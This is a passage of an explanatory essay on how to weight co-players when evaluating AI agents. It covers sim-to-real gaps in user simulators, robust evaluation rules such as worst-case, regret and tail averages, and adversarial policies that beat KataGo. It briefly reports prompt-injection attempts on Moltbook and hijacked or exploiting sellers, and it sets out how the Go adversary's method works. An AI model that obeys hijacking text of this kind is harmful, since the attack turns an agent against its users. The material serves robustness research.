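Training a model on human examples doesn't guarantee that it will imitate people well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four language models that other researchers had trained specifically to act like users or people. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, while two separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model without such training, scored 69.5, higher than all four.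 One of the trained models, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Many evaluators prompt a general-purpose language model to play the user instead of using records. The model then determines both how the simulated users behave and, across many conversations, how common each kind of behaviour is.

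Zhou and colleagues checked this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. Each of its 165 tasks gives the customer a goal, such as changing a booking, and a program checks afterwards whether the company's database is in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the same role. They ran every task three times with different groups of people, and also ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every run.

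The agent failed in 36.4% of tasks with people but in only 22.2% with the most favourable customer simulator, so an evaluator using that simulator would underestimate the failure rate by about two fifths. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators gave details early, stayed polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages.

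A better prompt may not fix this. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some features of its messages became more like those of people, but its overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human figures are also limited, because the participants were mostly English speakers in the United States and were acting out a customer's problem instead of dealing with their own.

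In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks and which people a simulator gets wrong. They chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each did four of the tasks with the same agent. The study grouped participants by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age. Most groups had about 40 people.

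With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is only about five points below the average simulated success rate, which is 50% by construction because the levels run evenly from 0% to 100%. Within the levels, however, the gap averaged 15.1 points, and errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the overall figures. Tasks on which the agent had never succeeded with the simulator had a success rate of 30.8% with people, while tasks with a simulated rate of 60% had 39%. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because with only five simulated runs per task, the agent could fail every time through bad luck.

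The simulator also represented some groups less accurately than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Reweighting the two groups can't correct this kind of error.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

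### Too little variety

A simulated population can match people on average and still contain too few unusual individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open language models and continued with the one whose average level of cooperation was closest to people's.

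On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the model's agents in 29.1%. Both populations started cooperative, became less so and then levelled off. But the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and 6.9 for the agents. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the standard deviations were much closer, at 15.8 points for people and 14.8 for the agents.

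The difference on the grid matters a great deal for estimates of how common a rare type is. If both distributions were bell-shaped, about 5.8% of people but only 0.3% of the simulated players would cooperate less than a tenth of the time. An error that large in the share of exploiters would be enough to change the verdict on the purchasing agent.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to add variety by replacing a fifth of the players with agents that chose at random. In the fixed networks, this brought the round-to-round changes closer to the human data, but it didn't correct how players responded to their neighbours' earlier choices.

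### The models behind other agents

When the co-players are AI agents, an evaluator can base the weights on usage statistics, for example by running 40% of the tests against a language model with 40% of the market. These weights may not match how often agents running on each model are encountered, because usage statistics count customers or queries, and a few very active agents can account for a large share of encounters, as on Moltbook. Agents running on the same model can also behave very differently, because their users can give them different goals.

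Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured how much this changes. They asked three models to write strategies for several social dilemmas, telling them to be either collective-minded or selfish. They then ran each strategy against every possible history of the other players' moves in a four-player game. In the public goods game, the cooperation rates were:

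| Model | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

If half of the users gave collective instructions and half gave selfish ones, replacing every Claude agent with a Gemini agent would lower cooperation from 38% to about 27%. Changing all the instructions from collective to selfish would lower Claude's cooperation rate by 60 percentage points.

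*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a real market. For a week, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. In two parallel simulated runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is sizeable given the median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

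The two results are compatible because Willis and colleagues changed the agent's goal, while the employees mostly changed how it bargained. An evaluator would therefore need to know how often each model appears with each kind of goal.

Little is publicly known about the makeup of the deployment population. In Anthropic's trading experiment, the company set the proportions of Opus and Haiku, every agent was a Claude model, and the traders were employees who volunteered. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which AI agents represent buyers and businesses, uses artificial consumer and business data. Both are useful for studying how agents trade, but their designers chose the populations.

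Moltbook's population did come from outside, but outside observers can't see the instructions that determine much of its agents' behaviour. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes these instructions as files, written by the agents' operators, that set each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. There are also far fewer independent operators than accounts. Li cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz that traced the 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A single operator could therefore change the behaviour of dozens of co-players at once.

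The platform's content provides one rough estimate of hostile behaviour. According to Li, the Simula Research Laboratory found that 2.6% of it contained attempts at prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack an agent that reads it. If 2.6% of sellers were exploiters, the purchasing agent would fail in 1.3% of deals and miss its target. But a hostile post takes almost no effort to write, and nobody has shown that office-supply markets attract the same share of attackers as a new social network.

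### Forecasting which behaviour will spread

If the current population is unknown or about to change, an evaluator can try to predict the future one. Such forecasts rest on the same assumption as the adapted population in CoopEval, that users switch to whatever earns more.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose one of the three models and one of the two instructions. After several games in groups, each user looked at a random other user and copied that person's choice with probability

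1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus their own and *β* sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Now and then, a user switched at random. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the outcome depended heavily on the size of the groups:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
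| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). Willis and colleagues think that small groups protect cooperation because some happen to contain only cooperative players, who then do very well. The rules of the public goods game probably contribute too, because a player who gives up one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

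*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) finds that population size can change which model wins even when the game stays the same. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up with fewer than 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. The paper uses payoffs from five models playing in various combinations to calculate which would spread through imitation.

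Qwen3-235B did best in a population of six, where everyone plays at the same table. It often stopped contributing in the last round, which made the group more likely to fail, but the player who contributes least at any one table keeps the most. When the chance of catastrophe was 90%, the population produced by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, agents are compared across many different tables, so losses from failed groups count against Qwen. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share, did best in this larger population when the chance of catastrophe was 50% or 90%. The winner changed with a population of only seven or eight agents.

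The estimates also depend on the imitation rule. Both studies use the formula above with *β* = 1, but they measure payoffs differently. Willis and colleagues scale them to lie between 0 and 1, so a user copies even the most successful person only 73% of the time, and the least successful 27% of the time. Huynh and colleagues use the game's own units, so a user copies someone five units ahead 99% of the time. They report that the winner can change if selection is weak or if they remove one of the five models. A forecast that leaves out one kind of co-player may therefore get the shares of all the others wrong.

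Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" and leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. To turn such a model into weights for the purchasing agent, someone would have to know how many sellers compete, how much of each other's profits they can see, and how readily they change their software. These are about as hard to find out as the shares.

### Weights without data

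Some researchers have tried to derive a population from general principles. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, proposed the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*. They wanted to define intelligence as the ability to do well among other intelligent agents, which requires saying who those other agents are. The procedure starts with simple agents and gradually favours successful ones:

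1. Draw an environment and several agents at random. The probability of each is 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An agent whose program is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely.
2. Let the agents interact, and record each one's average reward *R*, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Remove each agent with probability *δ*(1 − *R*)/2 + *ε*, and put a new one in its place. With *δ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, the most successful agent has a 1% chance of removal and the least successful a 51% chance.
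4. Occasionally replace the environment, so that agents which adapt to others do better than agents which specialise in one setting.
5. Repeat. How likely each agent is to be present after *i* steps determines its weight at degree *i*.

Nobody can carry this out exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every agent. The result also depends on the programming language, the number of agents, the number of steps and the chances of removal and replacement, none of which the theory specifies. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest building an approximation from tests in which agents that have proved their ability at one level become the co-players at the next. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) also describes the distribution as a theoretical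 construct and uses a few standard learning algorithms in its experiments instead.

Even an exact calculation would not give the company the estimate it needs, because the distribution gives high weight to agents that earn high rewards, and an agent can be common without being capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that many species far outnumber humans although their individual members adapt poorly. They remove this complication by giving all agents the same body, so that only behaviour affects survival. A deployment estimate has to include agents that persist despite low rewards. The confused person who sends orders to the wrong address earns less than a careful seller but is still common. The spiteful rival loses money on every sale but stays in business because its owner pays for the losses.

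Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later defined social intelligence as the weighted sum over line-ups described in the first section, but they left the weights open, so the definition doesn't specify a population. They suggest that an agent's weight could depend on its own social intelligence, if that could be measured, but they don't supply any values. An evaluator can enter either 0.49% or 5% for exploiters. The simplified form of the definition also gives a line-up the same weight in every environment, so fraudsters would have to be as common among sellers of printer paper as among sellers of gift cards.

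## What can be done when the deployment population is unknown?

An evaluator who can't defend any single figure for the share of exploiters can use one of several rules that lie between relying on a best guess and judging the agent by its worst co-player alone. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) arranges these rules by how much they rely on the best guess and by whether they measure payoff or regret. All of them need less information than a full set of deployment weights, but each requires the evaluator to make a choice that can decide the verdict.

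### The worst co-player, by payoff and by regret

The most cautious rule ignores frequencies. If the tested agent fails at rate *f*ᵢ with co-players of kind *i*, then

worst-case failure rate = the largest of *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ.

For scores other than failures, the equivalent is the *worst-case payoff*, the lowest payoff the agent gets with any kind of co-player. The purchasing agent's worst-case failure rate is 80%, and it depends only on the self-ruining sellers. If the agent began to fail with half of all hard bargainers instead of 2%, the worst-case rate would still be 80%. The evaluator doesn't need to know how common each kind of seller is, but has to decide which kinds to include, because adding one can determine the result.

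The rule stops being useful if some co-player defeats everyone. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study agents in unknown environments and imagine an opponent, called nature, that picks the environment. Nature could pick one in which every reward is zero, and then all agents would score the same. They therefore prefer regret:

regret with kind *i* = *f*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ\*,

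where *f*ᵢ\* is the lowest failure rate that any agent could achieve with that kind. The worst-case regret is the largest of these gaps. An agent that never bought anything would never fail, so the purchasing agent's regret has to be measured against agents that do buy what the company needs.

Suppose that any such agent would fail with at least 78% of self-ruining sellers and at least 5% of exploiters. (This excludes the warier rival, which does better with self-ruining sellers.) The purchasing agent's regret is then 2 percentage points with self-ruining sellers and 35 with exploiters, so a developer would turn to the exploiters, where there is much more to gain.

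To calculate regret, the evaluator has to choose a benchmark. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish a benchmark policy that is told which environment it is in from one that is told only how common each environment is. The first could refuse to deal with an exploiter from the start, while the second would have to work out whom it was dealing with, as the tested agent does, so the second's results are easier to match.

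Finding the best response to every co-player also takes a lot of computation. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) avoid this when they choose training partners. They create partners by mixing the agent's own behaviour with random actions, play several games with each, and keep the partners with whom the scores vary most. For a pass-or-fail result, the variance is *f*(1 − *f*), which is zero if the agent always fails or never does. It is 0.24 for exploiters and 0.16 for self-ruining sellers, so this rule also puts exploiters first.

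In five Overcooked kitchens, their agent averaged 94.4 with new partners, against 76.8 for the closest earlier method. A version that didn't select partners by variance still averaged 90.0, so most of the gain came from the wider range of partners. Selecting by variance can also favor unhelpful partners, because a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to deliver produces highly variable results but gives the agent nothing to learn.

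### Populations near the best guess

Most evaluators have some idea of the co-player frequencies, even if they don't fully trust it. In *distributionally robust optimization*, they define a set of populations around their best guess and use the agent's worst result across that set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

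A simple set contains every population that differs from the best guess in at most a share *m* of encounters. In the worst of these, encounters move from the group with the lowest failure rate to the group with the highest:

worst-case rate = best-guess rate + *m* × (highest *f* − lowest *f*).

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives this formula for small shifts. It also holds for larger shifts as long as the group with the lowest failure rate makes up at least the share of encounters being shifted. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) gives a more general form, which amounts to replacing the co-players in the easiest share *m* of encounters with the worst co-player.

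If 5% of encounters can shift, the purchasing agent's failure rate is 0.48% + 5% × (80% − 0.1%), or 4.5%. A 5% shift is larger than it sounds, because it makes self-ruining sellers about 500 times as common as in the best guess. A shift of about 0.65% is enough to push the agent over the company's 1% limit.

The evaluator therefore has to choose the size of the shift. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the set can shrink toward the best guess as data accumulates, but the evaluator can't tell from a log of past deals how far the market will move next year. The evaluator also has to choose how to measure distance. Kuhn and colleagues note that older methods, which fixed only features such as the mean, always let in some implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. This means the evaluator has to deal with implausible populations as well as implausible co-players.

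*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It evaluates a model by its worst performance over a set of plausible target distributions, and three sensitivity parameters determine how wide that set is.

Aggarwal and How use the best guess only to identify which types of opponent are rare. The evaluator picks a threshold *δ*. Any group of types that makes up at most *δ* of the best guess must stay at or below *δ* in total, and everything else can change freely. With *δ* = 1%, exploiters and self-ruining sellers together can't exceed 1% of deals, but hard bargainers can rise from 9.5% to 99%. The worst population is then 99% hard bargainers and 1% self-ruining sellers, which gives a failure rate of 2.8%. This method suits a company that is sure saboteurs are rare but unsure how the rest of the market behaves.

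### The worst few percent of encounters

An evaluator can also keep the best guess and average only over its worst part. In finance, this average is known as *conditional value at risk*. If *α* is the share of encounters to include,

tail average = (sum of share × failure rate over the worst *α* of encounters) / *α*.

The worst 5% of the purchasing agent's deals consist of all the self-ruining sellers (0.01% of deals), all the exploiters (0.49%) and enough hard bargainers to make up the remaining 4.5%:

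(0.01% × 80% + 0.49% × 40% + 4.5% × 2%) / 5% = 5.9%.

The tail average would be 3.9% for the worst 10% of deals and 21% for the worst 1%. There is no standard value of *α*. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) think one level is unlikely to suit all applications and users.

Their results with Pythia-70M, a very small model, show how much this choice can matter in training. On a harmlessness score where higher is better, a version trained on its worst 10% of answers scored 8.5 on its worst 20% of answers, while a version trained on its worst 90% scored 5.6. On the worst 80% of answers, which is close to an ordinary average, the two versions scored 9.1 and 8.7.

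The evaluator must also decide how to rank the deals. The 5.9% comes from ranking them by how often the agent fails with that kind of seller. Ranking them by outcome would put every failed deal in the worst 5%, and the tail average would be 0.48% / 5%, or 9.7%. For any agent that fails in less than 5% of deals, this average is the failure rate multiplied by 20, so it adds nothing to a comparison between agents. Ranking by outcome becomes informative when losses differ in size.

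According to Kuhn and colleagues, a broad class of risk measures equal the worst average over some set of populations. When the measure is the average over the worst 5% of encounters, the set contains every population in which no co-player is more than 20 times as common as in the best guess. In the worst of these populations, exploiters make up 9.8% of sellers and self-ruining sellers only 0.2%. A group missing from the best guess stays missing, because 20 times zero is zero. A 5% shift, by contrast, can bring in any group the evaluator has tested.

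Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used a tail average to compare eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them among the eleven, judged the harm in each answer, and the main measure was the average over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45. They argue that ordinary averages hide severe failures. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean harm score, 0.46 and 0.45, but tail averages of 3.50 and 3.78. However, these are the only two models whose ranks differ between the two measures, so the tail average added little to the ranking.

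The 901 prompts also count equally, and Abhishek and colleagues say that their method isn't meant to estimate real-world rates of harm. If the purchasing agent's co-players were weighted equally, the worst 5% of the pool would all be self-ruining sellers, and the tail average would be 80%. A tail average gives rare co-players the right weight only if the evaluator applies deployment weights first.

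The rules don't agree on which purchasing agent is better:

| Rule | What the evaluator must choose | Original agent | Warier rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Each group's share | 0.48% | 1.24% |
| Rare groups capped at 1% | Which groups are rare, and the cap | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Shift of up to 5% | Each group's share, the measure of distance and the size of the shift | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Worst 5% of encounters | Each group's share, the size of the tail and what to rank | 5.9% | 3.7% |
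| Worst group | Which groups to include | 80% | 20% |

The original agent does better under the first two rules, and the rival does better under the other three. The cap favours the original because it gives little weight to exploiters and self-ruining sellers, and the rival does worse than the original with all other co-players.

### Training against the worst mix of partners

The same rules can guide training. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train agents to work with partners they have never met. Most earlier methods assume a fixed distribution over training partners, often a uniform one. In their *minimax-Bayes* approach, nature picks the distribution that is worst for the agent, and the agent looks for the policy that does best under this threat:

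best guaranteed payoff = max over policies *π* of min over distributions *β* of Σ *β*(*s*) × *U*(*π*, *s*).

Here *s* is a line-up of partners from the pool, and *U*(*π*, *s*) is the agent's average payoff when it plays with that line-up. Some line-ups include copies of the agent itself.

With a finite pool, and a game with finitely many situations, moves and rounds, the payoff is the same whether nature or the agent moves first. This payoff is called the *value* of the game. The order makes no difference even though nature, moving second, can put all its weight on the partner that the agent handles worst, and the agent, moving second, can prepare for the exact mix that nature has chosen. This follows from the minimax theorem, because any policy is equivalent to a random choice among finitely many fixed plans, and the average payoff is linear both in the probabilities of the plans and in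 the probabilities of the partners.

In the earlier game where the tested agent has to match A with C or B with D, it can guarantee itself an average of 0.5 by playing A and B equally often. Nature can keep any agent from averaging more than 0.5 by mixing C and D equally, so the value of the game is 0.5.

An agent that solves the game therefore earns at least this value with any mix of partners from the pool, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member. No other policy has a higher guaranteed minimum. The agent may earn less with a partner from outside the pool, because nature can only mix partners that are in it.

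Villin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for new partners who behave much like those in the pool. If every new line-up is within a distance *ε* of one in the pool, the minimum falls by less than

*ε* × (number of rounds)² × (largest reward in a round) / 2.

Their first experiment shows how loose this guarantee can be. Agents played the prisoner's dilemma for three rounds. In each round, both players got 4 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The pool had nine simple strategies, including always defecting and tit for tat. The researchers then tested the agents with 512 new strategies at a distance of up to 0.5, which means that the chance of cooperating at any point differed by up to 25 percentage points. The formula allows a drop in payoff of 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2, or 11.25. The best guaranteed payoff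 was 3 and nobody can score below zero, so the theorem gives no protection here.

The agents scored as follows:

| Training | Average, pool | Lowest, pool | Largest regret, pool | Average, new partners | Lowest, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
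| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

On the pool, each of the first three agents performs best on the measure it was trained for. The agent trained for worst-case payoff mostly defects, because no agent can earn more than 3 from a partner that always defects. Its regret is 9 because two copies of it earn 3 each when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. The agent trained to minimize regret gives up 0.74 of the guaranteed minimum and cuts its largest regret by more than half.

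The unchanged minimum of 3.00 is weak evidence of how the agent would do with new partners. Villin and colleagues explain that this agent's worst line-up is a copy of itself, which is the same in both tests. They also found that nature had paired it only with defectors, so it never learned what to do with a partner who cooperates. They suggest that another policy could have the same minimum and do better in other line-ups.

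The second experiment used a cooking game like Overcooked, with two kitchens and 20 points for each soup delivered. The researchers trained ten partners with different degrees of selfishness and caution for the pool. They trained ten more for the test using the same procedure with a different random seed. They also used partners from Melting Pot, an existing collection of tests for groups of agents.

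| Training | Lowest score, pool | Lowest score, new partners | Lowest score, Melting Pot | Largest regret, pool | Largest regret, new partners | Largest regret, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 225 | 66 | 225 | 266 | 266 | 118 |
| Worst-case regret | 144 | 65 | 149 | 231 | 248 | 187 |
| Equal weights | 97 | 34 | 106 | 358 | 327 | 228 |
| Copies of itself only | 16 | 7 | 29 | 461 | 368 | 293 |

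The payoff-trained agent's lowest score fell from 225 with the pool to 66 with new partners, even though the same procedure produced both groups. With new partners, its lowest score was still almost twice that of the agent trained with equal weights, and its average was also higher, at 196 against 151.

Agents trained for payoff and agents trained to reduce regret had almost the same lowest score with new partners, and the gap in regret was within the variation between runs. On Melting Pot, the payoff-trained agent did better on both measures, including regret, which the other agent was trained to reduce. One explanation Villin and colleagues offer is that their estimates of the best responses were too rough.

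These results don't isolate the benefit of preparing for the worst mix. Training with equal weights should give the highest average on the pool, since it optimizes for that average, but the resulting agent averaged 210, against 267 for the payoff-trained agent. The equal-weight training evidently fell short of the best achievable average. Villin and colleagues think the changing mix of partners may have sped up learning by working like a curriculum.

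Training for payoff also needs a pool of partners with whom the agent's choices always make some difference, which Villin and colleagues assume. If one partner could cancel out everything the agent did, nature would always pick that partner and the agent would learn nothing.

### Does regret make plausibility judgements unnecessary?

If regret automatically removes hopeless cases, an evaluator could perhaps put every generated co-player in the pool without asking which are plausible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) confirms part of this. Searching for high regret avoids environments that are too easy or impossible, whereas searching for low payoff tends to select impossible ones. With the 78% assumed earlier, regret also discounts the self-ruining sellers.

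The warier rival shows what happens without that assumption. It fails with only 20% of self-ruining sellers, so the original agent's regret with them is at least 60 points. With exploiters, the rival fails 10% of the time, and the known gap is 30 points. Regret therefore again puts more weight on the self-ruining sellers, who appear in only one deal in 10,000. It discounts co-players that no agent could do well with, but it can still give a lot of weight to beatable co-players that an agent will never meet. For this reason, GOAT, which searched for high regret, needed a frozen model to keep out partners with secret handshakes.

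Aggarwal and How demonstrate the drawback with an invented game. A team faces one of three types of opponent, with estimated probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. It can choose among three plans that each suit one type and two all-round plans. To minimize worst-case regret, it should use the plan for the rarest type 39% of the time. If the probability of that type can't exceed 15%, the team should never use that plan, and should instead use the plan for the first type 46% of the time and one of the all-round plans 54%.

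They then compared these strategies over all populations within the 15% cap. The strategy that ignored frequencies had the lowest average payoff and the lowest worst-case payoff of all the methods they tried. The capped regret strategy had the highest average payoff, 0.735, against 0.696 for a strategy that maximized worst-case payoff under the same cap. But its worst-case payoff was lower, at 0.435 against 0.627. Even with an agreed cap, the evaluator has to choose whether to optimize for payoff or regret.

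Regret can also be high when the agent is already doing as well as it can. Beukman and colleagues describe two mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. An agent that guesses averages 0 in each maze, so its regret is 1 in both, although no agent could do better without knowing which maze it is in. A search for the highest regret keeps selecting these two mazes over others where the agent could still improve. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the mazes with the highest regret and then reducing regret in the rest.

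The hijacked seller creates the same problem, because it behaves exactly like a trusted one until a large payment arrives. The best response is to withhold the payment from a hijacked seller and to pay a trusted one, so an agent that can't tell them apart will have regret with at least one of them. How much that regret should count depends on how often sellers are hijacked.

A cap like Aggarwal and How's makes this judgement easier, because the evaluator needs only an upper limit on the share of unusual co-players, not an exact figure. If self-ruining sellers can make up at most 1% of deals, the purchasing agent's 60 points of regret with them add at most 0.6 points to its average regret. But the evaluator can't tell from the test results whether the sellers will stay within that limit.

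## Can an implausible co-player become a real one?

Setting a fixed weight, such as a cap on unusual sellers, means assuming that a co-player's frequency doesn't depend on the tested agent's weaknesses. That is reasonable for the confused person, who will send orders to the wrong address however well the purchasing agent copes. It is much less reasonable for exploiters, because if the agent fails in 40% of its deals with them, other sellers who learn of this have a reason to become exploiters too.

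To allow for this, an evaluator has to write the failure rate of an agent *a* as

*p*₁(*a*)*f*₁(*a*) + … + *p*ₙ(*a*)*f*ₙ(*a*),

where the shares *p* now depend on the agent as well as the failure rates *f*. The dependence matters when co-players gain from a weakness, can find it, and can copy the method or share it.

The safer purchasing agent can be a different one if exploiters become more common in response to the agent deployed. The earlier table compared the two agents at equal shares of exploiters, but the company will deploy only one, and that choice may affect the share. The original agent might attract exploiters until they make up 5% of sellers, which gives a failure rate of 2.28%. The warier rival fails with only 10% of exploiters and might leave their share at 0.49%, which gives a failure rate of 1.24%. The rival would then be the better choice, although it does worse at today's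 frequencies.

The theory of *performative prediction* deals with models whose deployment changes the data they receive. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this with a function D(*θ*), the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) applies the idea to evaluation by examining whether a new version of an agent is still an improvement once its own deployment has changed the world. It concludes that even a fixed outside check can select the wrong version.

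*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which evaluates AI buyers facing two sellers who choose how complicated to make their prices, also argues that a fixed test distribution may not fully describe deployment. But it cautions that a model of strategic behaviour doesn't by itself determine what competing sellers earn, so an evaluator still has to find that out.

### A novice that beats the strongest Go program

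The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, which was published in 2019 and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of their study. They trained *adversaries*, programs that learn only to beat one particular opponent.

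Each adversary started from random play and practised against frozen copies of KataGo. It faced early, weak versions first, then stronger ones that searched further ahead. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent this mistake and trained a second adversary. This one set up a small group of stones, led KataGo to encircle it, and then surrounded and captured the encircling stones. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

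When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is still a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it online. It played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

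Before this work, an evaluator who based weights on past games would have given such an opponent a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years. A generator restricted to play typical of strong humans would probably have excluded that opponent too.

### How people learned the method

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

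One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on the server at the time, and also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any opponent. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used the method against several top programs.

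The method then spread publicly. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post, gives players instructions, including to start a capturing race even if it looks impossible to win. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that a person could beat the best programs by "playing dumb", according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site.

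Finding the weakness took a lot of computing. The second adversary's training used the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics chip, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. A skilled player can learn the method from game records without that computing. A co-player's frequency can therefore stay at zero for years and then rise quickly once somebody discovers the method.

### What later defences achieved

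From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used a little search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for about 1,150 more processor days, it won 47% of games against the same version with much more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a program around a *vision transformer*, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was to blame. The results of both studies, all with adversaries that use rings, were:

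| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
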